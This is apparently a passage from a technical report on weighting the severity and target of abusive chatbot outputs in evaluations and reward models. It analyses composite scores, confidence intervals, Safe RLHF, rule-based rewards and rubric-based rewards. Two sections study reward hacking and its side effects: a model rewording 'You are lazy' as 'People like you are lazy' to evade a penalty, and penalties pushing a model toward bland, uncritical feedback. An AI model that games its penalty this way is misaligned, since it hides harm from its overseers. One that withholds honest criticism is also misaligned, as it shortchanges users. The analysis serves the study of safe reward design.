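Counting only the outputs that two detectors both flag would help most if the detectors made unrelated mistakes. In the example, adding a second detector of the same accuracy would then keep about 16 of the 20 attacks and only two or three false alarms. But real detectors tend to make the same mistakes. Zeng and colleagues found that only 35% of the messages flagged by both their patterns and the moderation classifier were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others were erotica and role-play full of profanity, which had misled both detectors.

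For an evaluation of this size, it would be simpler for a person to read the 67 marked outputs with the conversations they came from. That would remove most of the false alarms and keep about 18 of the 20 attacks. Training involves far too many replies to check them all this way, so detector errors affect the reward.

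## Combining severity and target into an evaluation score

An evaluator who knows how severe each reply is and whom it attacks still has to turn this into a result for the whole model. The simplest result is an average:

score = (s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + s_N w_N) / N

Here N is the number of replies tested, s is the severity of a reply (0 means no harm) and w is its target weight. A lower score is better.

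Suppose an attack on the user has a weight of 2 and everything else has a weight of 1. With invented severities, the five replies from the start of the report would score as follows:

| Reply | Severity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-directed attack | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Attack on Daniel | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Group statement | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Mention | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Requested insult | 1 | 2 | 2 |

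The score is 18 / 5, or 3.6. Without the target weight, it would be 2.6. The mention adds nothing to the score, whatever its weight, because its severity is zero. The requested insult keeps the higher weight but has a low severity.

N has to include the harmless replies. Suppose that in 10,000 replies each, one model produces a single attack of severity 5 and another produces 100 attacks of severity 4. Averaging over only the harmful replies gives scores of 5 and 4, so the far more abusive model looks better. The score also depends on the prompts. Shi and colleagues suggest comparing models by average harm severity, but the requests in their test average 5.08 out of 10 for harm, and ordinary users' requests are presumably much milder.

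An evaluator also needs a rule for outputs with two targets. "You are a stupid [slur]" attacks the user and demeans a group, so counting its full severity under both targets would count the same harm twice. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a guide to building single scores such as those used to rank countries, warns about such double counting. The evaluator can rate the personal harm and the group harm separately, then add them. A simpler solution is to count the output once, under the higher weight, but its severity rating must then reflect the slur.

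### Two models that fail in different ways

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 10,000 replies each. Every attack has a severity of 1, and each output has only one target.

| | User-directed attacks | Group statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Model B | 2 | 30 | 32 |

With equal weights, A is better, with a total of 22 to B's 32. If a user-directed attack counts w times as much as a group statement, the weighted totals are 12w + 10 for A and 2w + 30 for B. The totals are equal at 34 when w is 2, and B is better when w is higher.

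For any two models like these, the weight at which the ranking flips is:

threshold = (extra group statements by B) / (extra user-directed attacks by A) = 20 / 10 = 2

The threshold changes if the two kinds of attack differ in severity. For example, if the group statements were 1.5 times as severe as the personal attacks, a user-directed attack would need a weight above 3 to put B ahead.

The survey evidence includes ratios above and below 2. In Patel and Wang's study of students of color, the ratio of personal to vicarious exposure was 2.3 for depression and 1.9 for anxiety per scale point, but about 1 or less per standard deviation. An evaluator would choose B using the 2.3 figure and A using any of the others.

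None of these ratios is a measured target weight, because the surveys did not match the content of the attacks or show that the attacks caused the distress. The ratios also leave out any harm from readers outside the group who believe a statement about it.

### Five designs

Multiplying severity by a weight is only one way to use information about the target. The table shows how the two models would fare under five designs, using totals per 10,000 replies.

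| Design | Rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Every attack counts as 1 | 22 | 32 | A |
| Multiplied weights | Severity × 3 if the user is the target | 46 | 36 | B |
| Added penalty | Severity + 2 if the user is the target | 46 | 36 | B |
| Strict priority | Compare user-directed attacks first | 12 | 2 | B |
| Separate reporting | No total | 12 and 10 | 2 and 30 | Not decided |

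Using equal weights means assuming that a personal attack and a group statement of the same severity do the same harm. This is a reasonable default when the evidence is poor, but it is still a choice. The European Commission handbook points out that equal weighting doesn't mean "no weights", and calls weights "essentially value judgements". The totals of 22 and 32 also don't show that A attacks its users six times as often as B.

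An evaluator who multiplies severity by a target weight assumes that the target's identity makes every attack worse by the same factor. With a weight of 3, an insult of severity 1 scores 3 and a threat of severity 8 scores 24. Multiplication requires a severity scale with a true zero, and the actual factor may differ between attacks.

Multiplication has a useful property, which is that a factor of zero removes the whole score. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of whether models help with dangerous scientific questions, relies on this:

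harm = severity of the question × refusal indicator × (executability + new risk) / 8

The question's severity is rated from 1 to 5. Executability and new risk, each rated from 1 to 4, measure how usable the answer is and how much danger it adds. The score is also multiplied by a refusal indicator, which is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't, so a refusal scores zero. That makes sense for a question about a dangerous experiment. But a model that refused and called the user an idiot would also score zero, so an evaluator of insults shouldn't use that factor.

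Adding a penalty counts being singled out as a fixed amount of extra harm, whatever the attack says. In the example, this can give the same scores as multiplication because every attack has a severity of 1. But for the threat of severity 8, a penalty of 2 gives a score of 10 instead of 24. The same penalty triples the score of the mildest insult, which seems excessive.

The penalty also has to be on the same scale as severity. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) shows why. The challenge ranked 11 teams by adding up several components. When the organizers later varied the numerical scale of one component and the weight on another, modest changes put different teams first. They recommend putting all components on a common scale before adding them.

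When the score is a sum, a model can make up for one failing by doing better on another. If an attack on a user counts three times as much as a demeaning statement about a group, one fewer attack offsets three more statements. A sum is therefore unsuitable for anyone who thinks that no number of polite replies to users can make up for demeaning a minority.

Strict priority prevents this kind of trade. The evaluator compares user-directed attacks first and looks at group statements only to break a tie. B would then win even if it made 3,000 group statements. If group statements came first, A would win. Exact ties are uncommon, so the second category would rarely matter. A difference of one attack could decide the comparison, even though it could easily be due to chance.

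I find strict priority hard to justify for insults, but it makes more sense for outputs such as encouraging a suicidal user to die. A less extreme version sets a limit on the most serious category and sums the rest. For example, with a limit of five user-directed attacks per 10,000 replies, A would fail and B would pass.

Reporting the categories separately avoids choosing a weight. It works best when one model is better in every category, since every positive weight then gives the same ranking. It doesn't settle the choice between A and B, and readers who want a winner may add the columns, which weights them equally.

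Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers abuse on its social networks by policy area, with separate figures for hateful conduct and for bullying and harassment. These categories roughly match attacks on groups and attacks on individuals. Meta says that software has more trouble finding bullying because it is so personal, so the company relies partly on users to report it. A difference between two categories can therefore partly reflect how easy each one is to detect.

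### A dispute over weights at Facebook

Facebook's experience suggests that choosing weights can be as contentious as measuring harm. In *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) used internal documents to describe a project that assigned numerical scores to types of attack based on their perceived harm. The project made removing "Gay people are disgusting" a higher priority than removing "Men are pigs."

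Both sentences are about groups, so these weights depended on which group was targeted, not on whether the target was a person or a group. Facebook stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, although they still counted as hate speech under its rules. According to the documents, this led to about 10,000 fewer deletions a day.

A year later, Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021) reported that the company's researchers had recommended going further. They wanted to retune the system to find and delete hate speech against Black, Jewish, LGBTQ, Muslim and mixed-race people, because surveyed users had rated those posts the worst. Facebook's leaders rejected this in favour of a "politically neutral" approach, though a spokesman said the company had adopted parts of the plan.

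Although the researchers had survey evidence, the executives could still object that treating groups differently was unfair. A target weight that depends only on whether the target is the user avoids that objection but ignores differences in how much groups suffer from an attack. If an evaluator publishes the weights, other people can at least recalculate the score.

### The Contextual Stress Framework

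The designs above weight each output, but Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, propose weighting the people who receive it. In their Contextual Stress Framework, a text becomes toxic only when an audience, in a particular context, sees it as breaking a norm and feels stress as a result.

One of their examples is a hostile, profane message in Chinese sent to someone who can't read Chinese. It scores low because it has no effect on the recipient, but it would score higher if sent to someone who understood it.

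The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how strongly each audience member sees the message as breaking the relevant norms. This is ν, from 0 to 1.
2. Estimate how much stress the message causes that person. This is σ, also from 0 to 1.
3. Combine the two into that person's toxicity contribution, τ. Berezin and colleagues leave the exact function open but suggest the product, ν × σ, or whichever of the two is smaller.
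4. Combine the contributions. One option is a weighted average, T = Σ wₐτₐ, where wₐ is the weight of audience member a and all the weights add up to 1.

Both components are necessary. A roast that a user asked for might not break any norm, and bad medical news might cause stress without breaking one, so each would score zero.

Suppose a chatbot in a group chat calls one of five people "a stupid [slur]". These figures are invented:

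| Person | Norm violation (ν) | Stress (σ) | Contribution (ν × σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Each of four onlookers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

If everyone has a weight of 0.2, the message scores 0.27. If the target has a weight of 0.6 and each onlooker has 0.1, it scores 0.50. Berezin and colleagues say that weights can reflect exposure or relevance, and that evaluators who want to protect people may give more weight to those who are vulnerable or directly targeted.

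This position paper gives no measured weights, so the 0.6 in the example is as much a guess as a target weight of 3. The target weight may also count the same harm twice, because the target's contribution already reflects their greater stress. That contribution is 0.72, but would be 0.18 at the onlookers' stress level of 0.2. Giving the person under attack any further weight is a legitimate moral choice, but not a finding about harm.

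The weights also don't help in the most common case, a private chat, where the user is the only audience member and so must have a weight of 1. The framework can still score "You are a stupid [slur]" above "Every [slur] is stupid", but only if the user sees the first as a worse violation or finds it more stressful. Evaluators can rarely measure that stress. Berezin and colleagues suggest using heart rate, other physical signals and the tone of people's replies, but only the tone of replies is available for most chat logs.

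For statements about a group, an evaluator could add absent members to the audience, but people who never see a message feel no stress from it, so they contribute zero. The score would still leave out any damage done when other readers come to think worse of the group. Because the weights add up to 1, T is an average, so a post read by a million people can get the same score as one read by ten.

### Counting the audience

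Facebook's approach included the number of readers. Schultz (2018), in *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, gave the company's formula as:

total impact = views × impact per view

The impact of content includes harm to the people who see it and to the wider community. Schultz, then Facebook's head of analytics, said that views were easy to count but that the company couldn't numerically compare the impact of, say, hate speech and graphic violence. The company ranked such harms by priority instead.

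The same idea works for chatbots. In a private chat, a group statement reaches one reader, so its expected harm is:

private harm = p × m + (1 − p) × b

- **p** is the probability that the reader belongs to the group.
- **m** is the harm if a member reads the statement.
- **b** is the harm if somebody else reads it, including anything that reader later says or does to the group because of it.

If the text is published and V people read it, the expected harm is:

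published harm = V × [p × m + (1 − p) × b] + L

Here p is the share of readers who belong to the group, and L is any further loss of standing because people know that others can see the statement too.

Suppose a private attack on the user does 2 units of harm, and a group statement does 1 unit when a member reads it. The target weight is then 2 divided by the expected private harm of the group statement:

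| Chance that the reader is a member | b = 0 | b = 0.2 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 7.1 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If outsiders do no harm after reading a group statement, and only one reader in ten is a member, a user-directed attack should count 20 times as much as a group statement. If each outsider's reading leads to 3 units of harm, the attack should count only 0.7 times as much, so the group statement is worse. Arguing that group harm should count fully amounts to claiming that b or L is large, and the experiments on readers' attitudes don't measure either precisely.

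The surveys of online racism correspond to the bottom row, because they asked people about attacks on their own group. Even if a personal attack did only as much harm as a group statement does to a member who reads it, the weight would exceed 2 if b were zero and fewer than half of the readers were members. B would then overtake A.

An evaluator should make this adjustment only once. If raters judged severity while imagining a member of the group, the evaluator still has to allow for p. If they imagined a typical user, their ratings may already include it.

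Kempermann and colleagues had their judge separately rate how likely advice was to harm a particular user and how severe the harm would be. Both scales ran from 1 to 7, but a likelihood rating of 6 doesn't mean twice the probability of a 3, so calculating expected harm would require the judge to give an actual probability.

Publication can reverse which of the two attacks is more harmful. Suppose 1,000 people read a group statement, 10% of them are members of the group, and b and L are zero. The statement's expected harm is then 100 units. An attack on the user that reaches the same readers still has only one target. Even if public humiliation raised its harm from 2 units to 10, the group statement would do ten times as much harm.

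Most chatbot replies are never published, but if one group statement in 1,000 reached an audience of this size, the average expected harm would rise from 0.1 to about 0.2 units. Social media posts written by a model are usually published, so a weight chosen for private chats would be badly wrong for them.

### Showing a range of weights

Since nobody has measured the right weight, an evaluator has to choose one or show results under several. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a medical benchmark, takes the first approach. It tests AI systems on 100 cases that doctors had referred to specialists, along with altered versions of each case, and weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24.

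Wu and colleagues chose those numbers by trying a grid of weights and picking the lowest ones for which neighbouring weights gave nearly the same ranking of models. This makes the ranking stable, but it isn't evidence that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. In the example of models A and B, a weight of 20 is very stable because 19 and 21 also put B first, whether or not an attack on a user is 20 times as harmful.

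It's more informative to report the threshold. Medical researchers do something similar when they choose between treatments. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* describes working out how large a bias in the evidence would change the recommendation, and what the new recommendation would be. Experts then judge whether a bias of that size is plausible. For the two models, the question is whether an attack on a user is plausibly more than twice as bad as a group statement.

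With many models, an evaluator can recalculate the whole ranking with different weights. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking tasks, tried three alternative sets of weights, then tripled the weight of each category in turn. The ranking stayed fairly stable. But when *BenchScope* (2026) moderately varied the weights in a combined ranking of language models, the top model changed 19% of the time. The choice of tests affected that ranking even more than the weights did. For target weighting, the equivalent choice is whether to count attacks on absent people, requested insults and mentions at all.

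Rankings are most likely to change when models have similar scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found this pattern across 12 wordings of the instructions to a language-model judge. The safest and least safe of six models kept their places, while those in the middle sometimes swapped.

### Uncertainty from rare attacks

Attacks on users are rare in this example, so chance has a large effect on the counts. The usual error bar relies on a normal approximation, which works badly for such small counts. For model B's two attacks, it gives a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.8 attacks per 10,000 replies, which includes impossible negative values. For a model with no attacks, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never attacks anyone.

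Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several alternatives on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which never goes below zero, or a Bayesian calculation. These are the Wilson intervals for the two models:

| Target | Model A, per 10,000 replies | Model B, per 10,000 replies |
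|---|---|---|
| User | 12 (6.9 to 21.0) | 2 (0.5 to 7.3) |
| Group | 10 (5.4 to 18.4) | 30 (21.0 to 42.8) |

The difference in each row is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.01 for attacks on users and 0.002 for group statements). The evaluator can say with some confidence that A attacks users more often and B demeans groups more often. Which model is better overall is much less certain:

| Weight of a user-directed attack | Model A | Model B | Chance that B is really better |
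|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 | 1% |
| 1 | 22 | 32 | 9% |
| 2 | 34 | 34 | 49% |
| 3 | 46 | 36 | 76% |
| 5 | 70 | 40 | 93% |
| 10 | 130 | 50 | 98% |

The last column is an approximate Bayesian calculation that treats every possible rate of attack as equally likely beforehand. It assumes the weight is correct, the replies are independent and the detector made no mistakes. At a weight of 3, B has the better score, but there is about a one in four chance that A is the better model.

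The threshold is uncertain too. The best estimate is 2, but a rough 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 8. With 100,000 replies from each model and the same rates of attack, the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 2.7. More testing can therefore give a more precise threshold, but it can't show whether the true target weight is above or below it.

A model with no recorded attacks also needs a confidence interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method whose lower limit is zero when no harmful outputs appear. For zero attacks in 10,000 replies, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3.7 per 10,000, so the model's true rate could be higher than the two per 10,000 observed for B.

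All these intervals are too narrow if the replies aren't independent. A model that insults a user once may do it again in the same conversation, and ten replies to one prompt may be similar. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the correlation between results for versions of the same case was 0.5 to 0.85, so they calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole cases rather than individual answers. With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 replies would contain about as much information as 1,800 independent ones.

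An evaluator can resample whole conversations in the same way if they contain enough attacks. If the model made no attacks, no resample will contain any, and the interval will again have zero width.

How the evaluator divides the 10,000 replies among prompts also matters. One reply to each of 10,000 prompts covers many situations but can miss a prompt that produces an insult once in 1,000 attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some requests produced harmful outputs only after 10,000 or more attempts. It combines methods for steering a model with rare-event statistics to estimate such small probabilities from fewer samples. The tests used harmful requests, not insults, but a chatbot with millions of users could easily produce an attack that ordinary tests had missed.

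## Severity weights in reward models

A target weight in an evaluation affects how finished models rank, while one in a reward model affects what a language model learns to write. Training can also change the model in ways the developer didn't want.

Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the ideal result:

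new share of a reply ∝ old share × e^(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the drift penalty. With β = 0.5, if one reply scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Small differences in reward can therefore change behaviour a lot.

### Preference labels and margins

In the usual method, annotators compare two replies and choose the better one. The reward model learns by minimizing this loss:

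loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The r terms are the reward model's scores for the two replies, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability. A developer could tell annotators to treat attacks on the user as worse, but the label records only which reply they ranked lower. If an attack on the user has severity 2 and a statement about a group has severity 3, multiplying the first by any target weight above 1.5 makes the attack on the user rank lower, so weights of 2 and 20 produce the same label.

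*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes one team that trained on preference probabilities instead of single choices. The probabilities carry more information but, like Bradley-Terry gaps, don't measure how much worse the losing reply is.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) introduced a margin, m, that records the size of the difference:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives an example in which the chosen reply is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, for a margin of 3. A target weight could multiply the severity of each reply before the subtraction. Suppose the reward model already scores the chosen reply 2 points higher than the rejected one. With no margin, the pressure to widen the gap is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a margin of 3, it is 0.73, about six times as strong.

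The margin helped Llama 2's helpfulness reward model on pairs where one reply was clearly better. It also pushed scores towards the extremes, and larger margins pushed them further. The scores might therefore not preserve a carefully chosen ratio between the severity weights for two kinds of attack. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because it helped less after the team scaled up the data.

### A separate model for harm

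Instead of mixing helpfulness and harm in one score, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Annotators ranked each pair of replies twice, once for each quality. They also labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. For each pair, the cost model minimizes:

loss = −log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse × C_worse) − log σ(s_better × C_better)

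C is the cost of a reply, and s is +1 if the annotators called the reply harmful and −1 if they called it harmless. The last two terms place the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero, so harmless replies have negative costs. A developer should apply a target weight only to positive costs, because multiplying a negative cost by the weight would make the reply look safer.

The language model then learns to maximize helpfulness while keeping cost below a limit, d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective as:

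average of [r − λ(c − d)]

The multiplier λ is a weight on harm that changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for models that handle images, gives the update rule:

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × J

J is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and α controls the step size. If λ is 1 and α is 0.1, an excess of 2 raises λ to 1.22, and an average cost 2 below the limit lowers it to 0.82. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, so at λ = 3, harm gets three quarters of the weight and helpfulness one quarter.

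Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply's cost to stay below the limit, but this is hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead. The average can stay below the limit even when one reply is a serious attack. If 99 replies each have a cost of −1 and one attack has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is below a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that address this, including one that requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

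Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, over three rounds, and human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful afterward. They used one cost model for all 14 categories, but their framework allows several costs with separate limits, so a developer could limit attacks on the user and statements about groups independently.

### Written rules

OpenAI's rule-based rewards make the reasons for a penalty easier to see. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a language model check each reply against short statements, such as whether it contains an apology. They added the results to the ordinary reward:

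total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ can be the probability that a particular statement about the reply is true, and each w is the weight given to that statement. A developer could give "attacks the user" a weight of −2 and "demeans a group" a weight of −1. If the judge is 90% sure that a reply attacks the user, the reward falls by 1.8.

The closest statement in the original set is "Judgmental", which covers language that criticizes the user's request or values, such as "That request is reprehensible." In a simplified rule for annotators, offered only as an illustration, a perfect refusal gets 7 points and loses one for each fault, such as judgmental language, while a refusal that contains disallowed content gets 1. This rule treats criticizing the user as far less serious than providing disallowed content.

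Mu and colleagues fitted their weights so that the total reward would put artificial examples in the desired order, rather than basing them on measurements of harm. Their method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. The judge's accuracy rose from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest.

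### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI later moved from teaching models when to refuse to teaching them how to give a safe answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method behind GPT-5's safety training. Its reward is a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply that fully follows the safety policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness includes offering useful alternatives and supporting the user's well-being, so a good refusal can score well too.

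A target weight could lower the safety score further for attacks on the user, but its effect would depend on how helpful the reply was. Suppose an insult reduces safety from 1 to 0.5. A reply with a helpfulness of 0.9 loses 0.45 points of reward, while a poor refusal with a helpfulness of 0.2 loses only 0.1. Unless the judge also lowers the helpfulness score for the insult, the penalty does little to discourage insults in poor refusals.

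The four-level harm scale in the same paper is separate from this reward. Yuan and colleagues used it only to evaluate replies:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Low worst-case severity, or harm is extremely unlikely |
| Low | Moderate worst-case severity, but harm is unlikely |
| Moderate | Moderate worst-case severity and a real chance of harm |
| High | High worst-case severity, or moderate to severe harm is likely |

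The judge has to identify the category, likelihood and severity of the harm, but not its target. The scale also combines severity with likelihood, so a grade of "negligible" could mean either that the harm would be minor or that it is extremely unlikely. Most single insults would probably get low grades regardless of whom they attacked, as on Shi and colleagues' scale.

The method worked well on the problems it was designed for. Yuan and colleagues tested models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than the older o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. These models differ in many ways besides safety training, so a controlled comparison is better evidence. There, the new method improved safety on unclear requests, left it about the same on the others, and raised helpfulness on malicious requests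 by more than a point on a four-point scale.

On 620 prompts about biological risks, GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less serious than o3's, with 14.7% rated moderately or highly harmful against 42.7%. Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new method's replies safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the new method's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and refusal training's in 30%.

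These results are weak evidence about insults. Illicit activity made up 67% of the prompts, and hate, which included harassment, made up 14%. The results don't distinguish attacks on users from statements about groups. The prompts also came from safety-related conversations, so they can't show how often a model insults someone who asks an ordinary question.

### Setting weights one behaviour at a time

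Gaebler, Isley and colleagues came closer to a reward with an adjustable target weight in *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026). They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 items, each describing one behaviour with a scoring scale, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A reply's reward is the weighted sum of its scores.

The starting weights came from rankings that a language model made by applying the constitution. A developer can then change the weight of any item by hand, or change several together as a category. For example, the researchers increased the reward for helpfulness by raising the weights of four items at once.

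They tested this on three open models with 12 to 20 billion parameters. Raising the helpfulness weight made replies both more helpful and more harmful, including in categories they had kept out of training, which contained requests for insulting and discriminatory content. This shows that a weight can affect how a model handles requests for insults, but they didn't test a target weight or measure unprompted attacks on users.

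To weight severity by target, a developer would need separate items for attacks on the user, attacks on other individuals and statements about groups. Weights of −2, −1 and −1 would make each point on the first scale count twice as much as a point on the others. An attack on the user would then receive double the penalty of a comparable attack on another target only if a given score meant the same severity on every scale.

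Separate items also make mistakes easier to find. For one of the three models, the fitted weight on sycophancy (changing a judgment to please the user) was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues could see this and reverse it. In another experiment, they biased the preference labels towards gender stereotypes. Conventional reward models passed much of this bias to the language model, while the rubric-based reward passed on little. The rubric's discrimination item records whether the model treats people differently, but not which gender benefits. An item for attacks on the user could similarly make it harder for biased raters to teach the model that some users matter less.

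The experiments used a fairly gentle form of training. The researchers wrote or collected a fixed set of replies, selected the highest-scoring ones and trained the model to imitate them. The model therefore could not search for new wordings that would score well, so the results are less informative about stronger optimization.

### How existing reward models score slurs and identity terms

Adding a target weight to an existing reward model can also amplify the faults it already has. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had vocabularies of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words). These are some of the scores from a small model based on Google's Gemma 2:

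| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "love" | 4.34 |
| "blacks" | −9.25 |
| "murderers" | −9.50 |
| An anti-gay slur | −9.50 |

The model scored a word for a group of people only 0.25 above a slur, a gap of less than 2% of the distance between "love" and the slur. Another model scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists". The word for the group and "homosexuals" can both sound dated or rude, but the problem extended to more neutral terms. Volunteers on a ranking website placed "Black people" around 203rd among some 7,500 things, people and concepts, while the ten reward models placed it 6,591st on average.

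Christian and colleagues searched short sequences of tokens and found that a reward model gave "Jews" one of its lowest scores as an answer for both the greatest and the worst thing ever. Calling Jews the worst thing ever is hateful and should score low, but calling them the greatest is odd without being demeaning. The model seems to have responded more to the word than to what the answer said about the group. The researchers suggest that identity terms appear too often in unsafe or rejected training examples.

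A developer who multiplied these low scores by a weight for group statements would also penalize harmless answers about the group. It would be safer to score attacks separately and apply the weight only to that score.

The reward models were also better at ranking good answers than at ranking bad ones. Their rankings agreed more with the volunteers' rankings for the top 100 items (a correlation of 0.19) than for the bottom 100 (0.08). A target weight depends on distinguishing between bad replies, which these models do less well.

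The study is limited by its one-word answers, which lack the context of a real chat, its unrepresentative sample of volunteers, and its use of models available by January 2025. None of the tests compared "You are a stupid [slur]" with "Every [slur] is stupid." The results still show why a developer should test a reward model on slurs and plain identity terms before relying on it.

### Keeping the harm and changing the wording

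Even an accurate penalty can lead a model to replace one bad behaviour with another. Lamparth and colleagues showed this with a penalty on long replies. As they increased it, the average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model also became more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Models trained without the penalty showed no such decline. The penalised model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and reply length would have missed the damage.

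The same thing could happen with insults. If "You are lazy" carries a heavy penalty, a model might learn to write "People like you are lazy." The new sentence still attacks the user and also demeans a group.

Suppose a reward model has learned to like sarcasm and gives both insults one point more than a polite reply. Before training, 9% of replies contain the direct insult, 1% contain the reworded one, and 90% are polite. The base penalty for an insult is 0.5 and β is 0.5. The formula for the ideal result of training then gives:

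| Penalty | "You are lazy" | "People like you are lazy" | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 4.5% | 54.9% |
| Weight 3 on the direct insult, none on the reworded one | 3.3% | 7.3% | 89.4% |
| Weight 3 on the direct insult, 1 on the reworded one | 3.4% | 2.8% | 93.7% |
| Weight 3 on both | 3.5% | 0.4% | 96.1% |

If the reworded insult carries no penalty, its frequency rises by more than 60% compared with having no penalties at all. The total number of insults still falls sharply, because most of the probability moves to polite replies. Penalizing attacks is therefore still worthwhile, but the penalty should cover both wordings. A detector that misses "people like you" can also make a target weight look more successful than it is.

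Testing the reward model on a fixed set of replies can't rule this out, because the trained model may write replies that the set doesn't contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same test results are compatible with a successful correction, a shift to another fault, or an overcorrection. Which of these occurs depends partly on the language model the developer starts with. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward models and found that none was published with enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes.

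### Suppressing honest criticism

A heavy target weight can also make a model avoid anything that might sound like an attack. Suppose a user asks for feedback on an essay. A frank reply has a helpfulness of 0.8, but there is a 20% chance that the judge reads it as an attack. A bland reply has a helpfulness of 0.6 and no such risk. With a base penalty of 0.5 and a target weight of w, the expected reward of the frank reply is:

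0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.1w

| Target weight | Frank reply | Bland reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The frank reply scores higher than the other reply at a weight of 1 and lower at a weight of 3. When β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is small, training can turn this small difference in score into a nearly complete change in behavior. If the model initially writes both replies equally often and β is 0.02, it ends up writing the frank reply more than 99% of the time at weight 1 and less than 1% of the time at weight 3.

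The highest safe weight depends on how often the judge mistakes criticism for an attack. If that chance fell from 20% to 5%, the frank reply would score higher at any weight below 8. A developer who wants a heavy weight therefore needs a judge that rarely flags harmless replies as attacks, especially feedback. But if the 20% represents users who really would feel attacked, some of the penalty is justified, and the frank reply may need a kinder tone.

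The product used for safe-completions gives a different result. If the safety score is 0 when the judge flags an attack and 1 otherwise, the frank reply's expected reward is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The frank reply still beats the bland one, and no target weight can change that because the safety score can't go below zero. This protects honest criticism in the example, but it also limits how strongly a developer can penalize a vicious attack.

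Another remedy is to penalize blandness. Gaebler and colleagues have separate items for excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback, so a developer can discourage both. In the example, a penalty of 0.15 for being too soft would reduce the bland reply's reward to 0.45, and the frank reply would score higher even at a weight of 3.

### Weighted penalties or fixed limits

A developer using a weighted penalty decides how bad an attack is and accepts however many attacks result. The developer can instead set a fixed limit on the number of attacks, and training then adjusts the weight to meet that limit.

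In the feedback example, suppose the judge may flag no more than 5% of replies as attacks. If every frank reply has a 20% risk of being flagged, the best policy is to be frank a quarter of the time, which gives an average helpfulness of 0.65. The multiplier settles where frank and bland replies have equal value, which corresponds to a target weight of 2. If some essays are riskier to criticize than others, the model can be frank only with users who are unlikely to take it badly.

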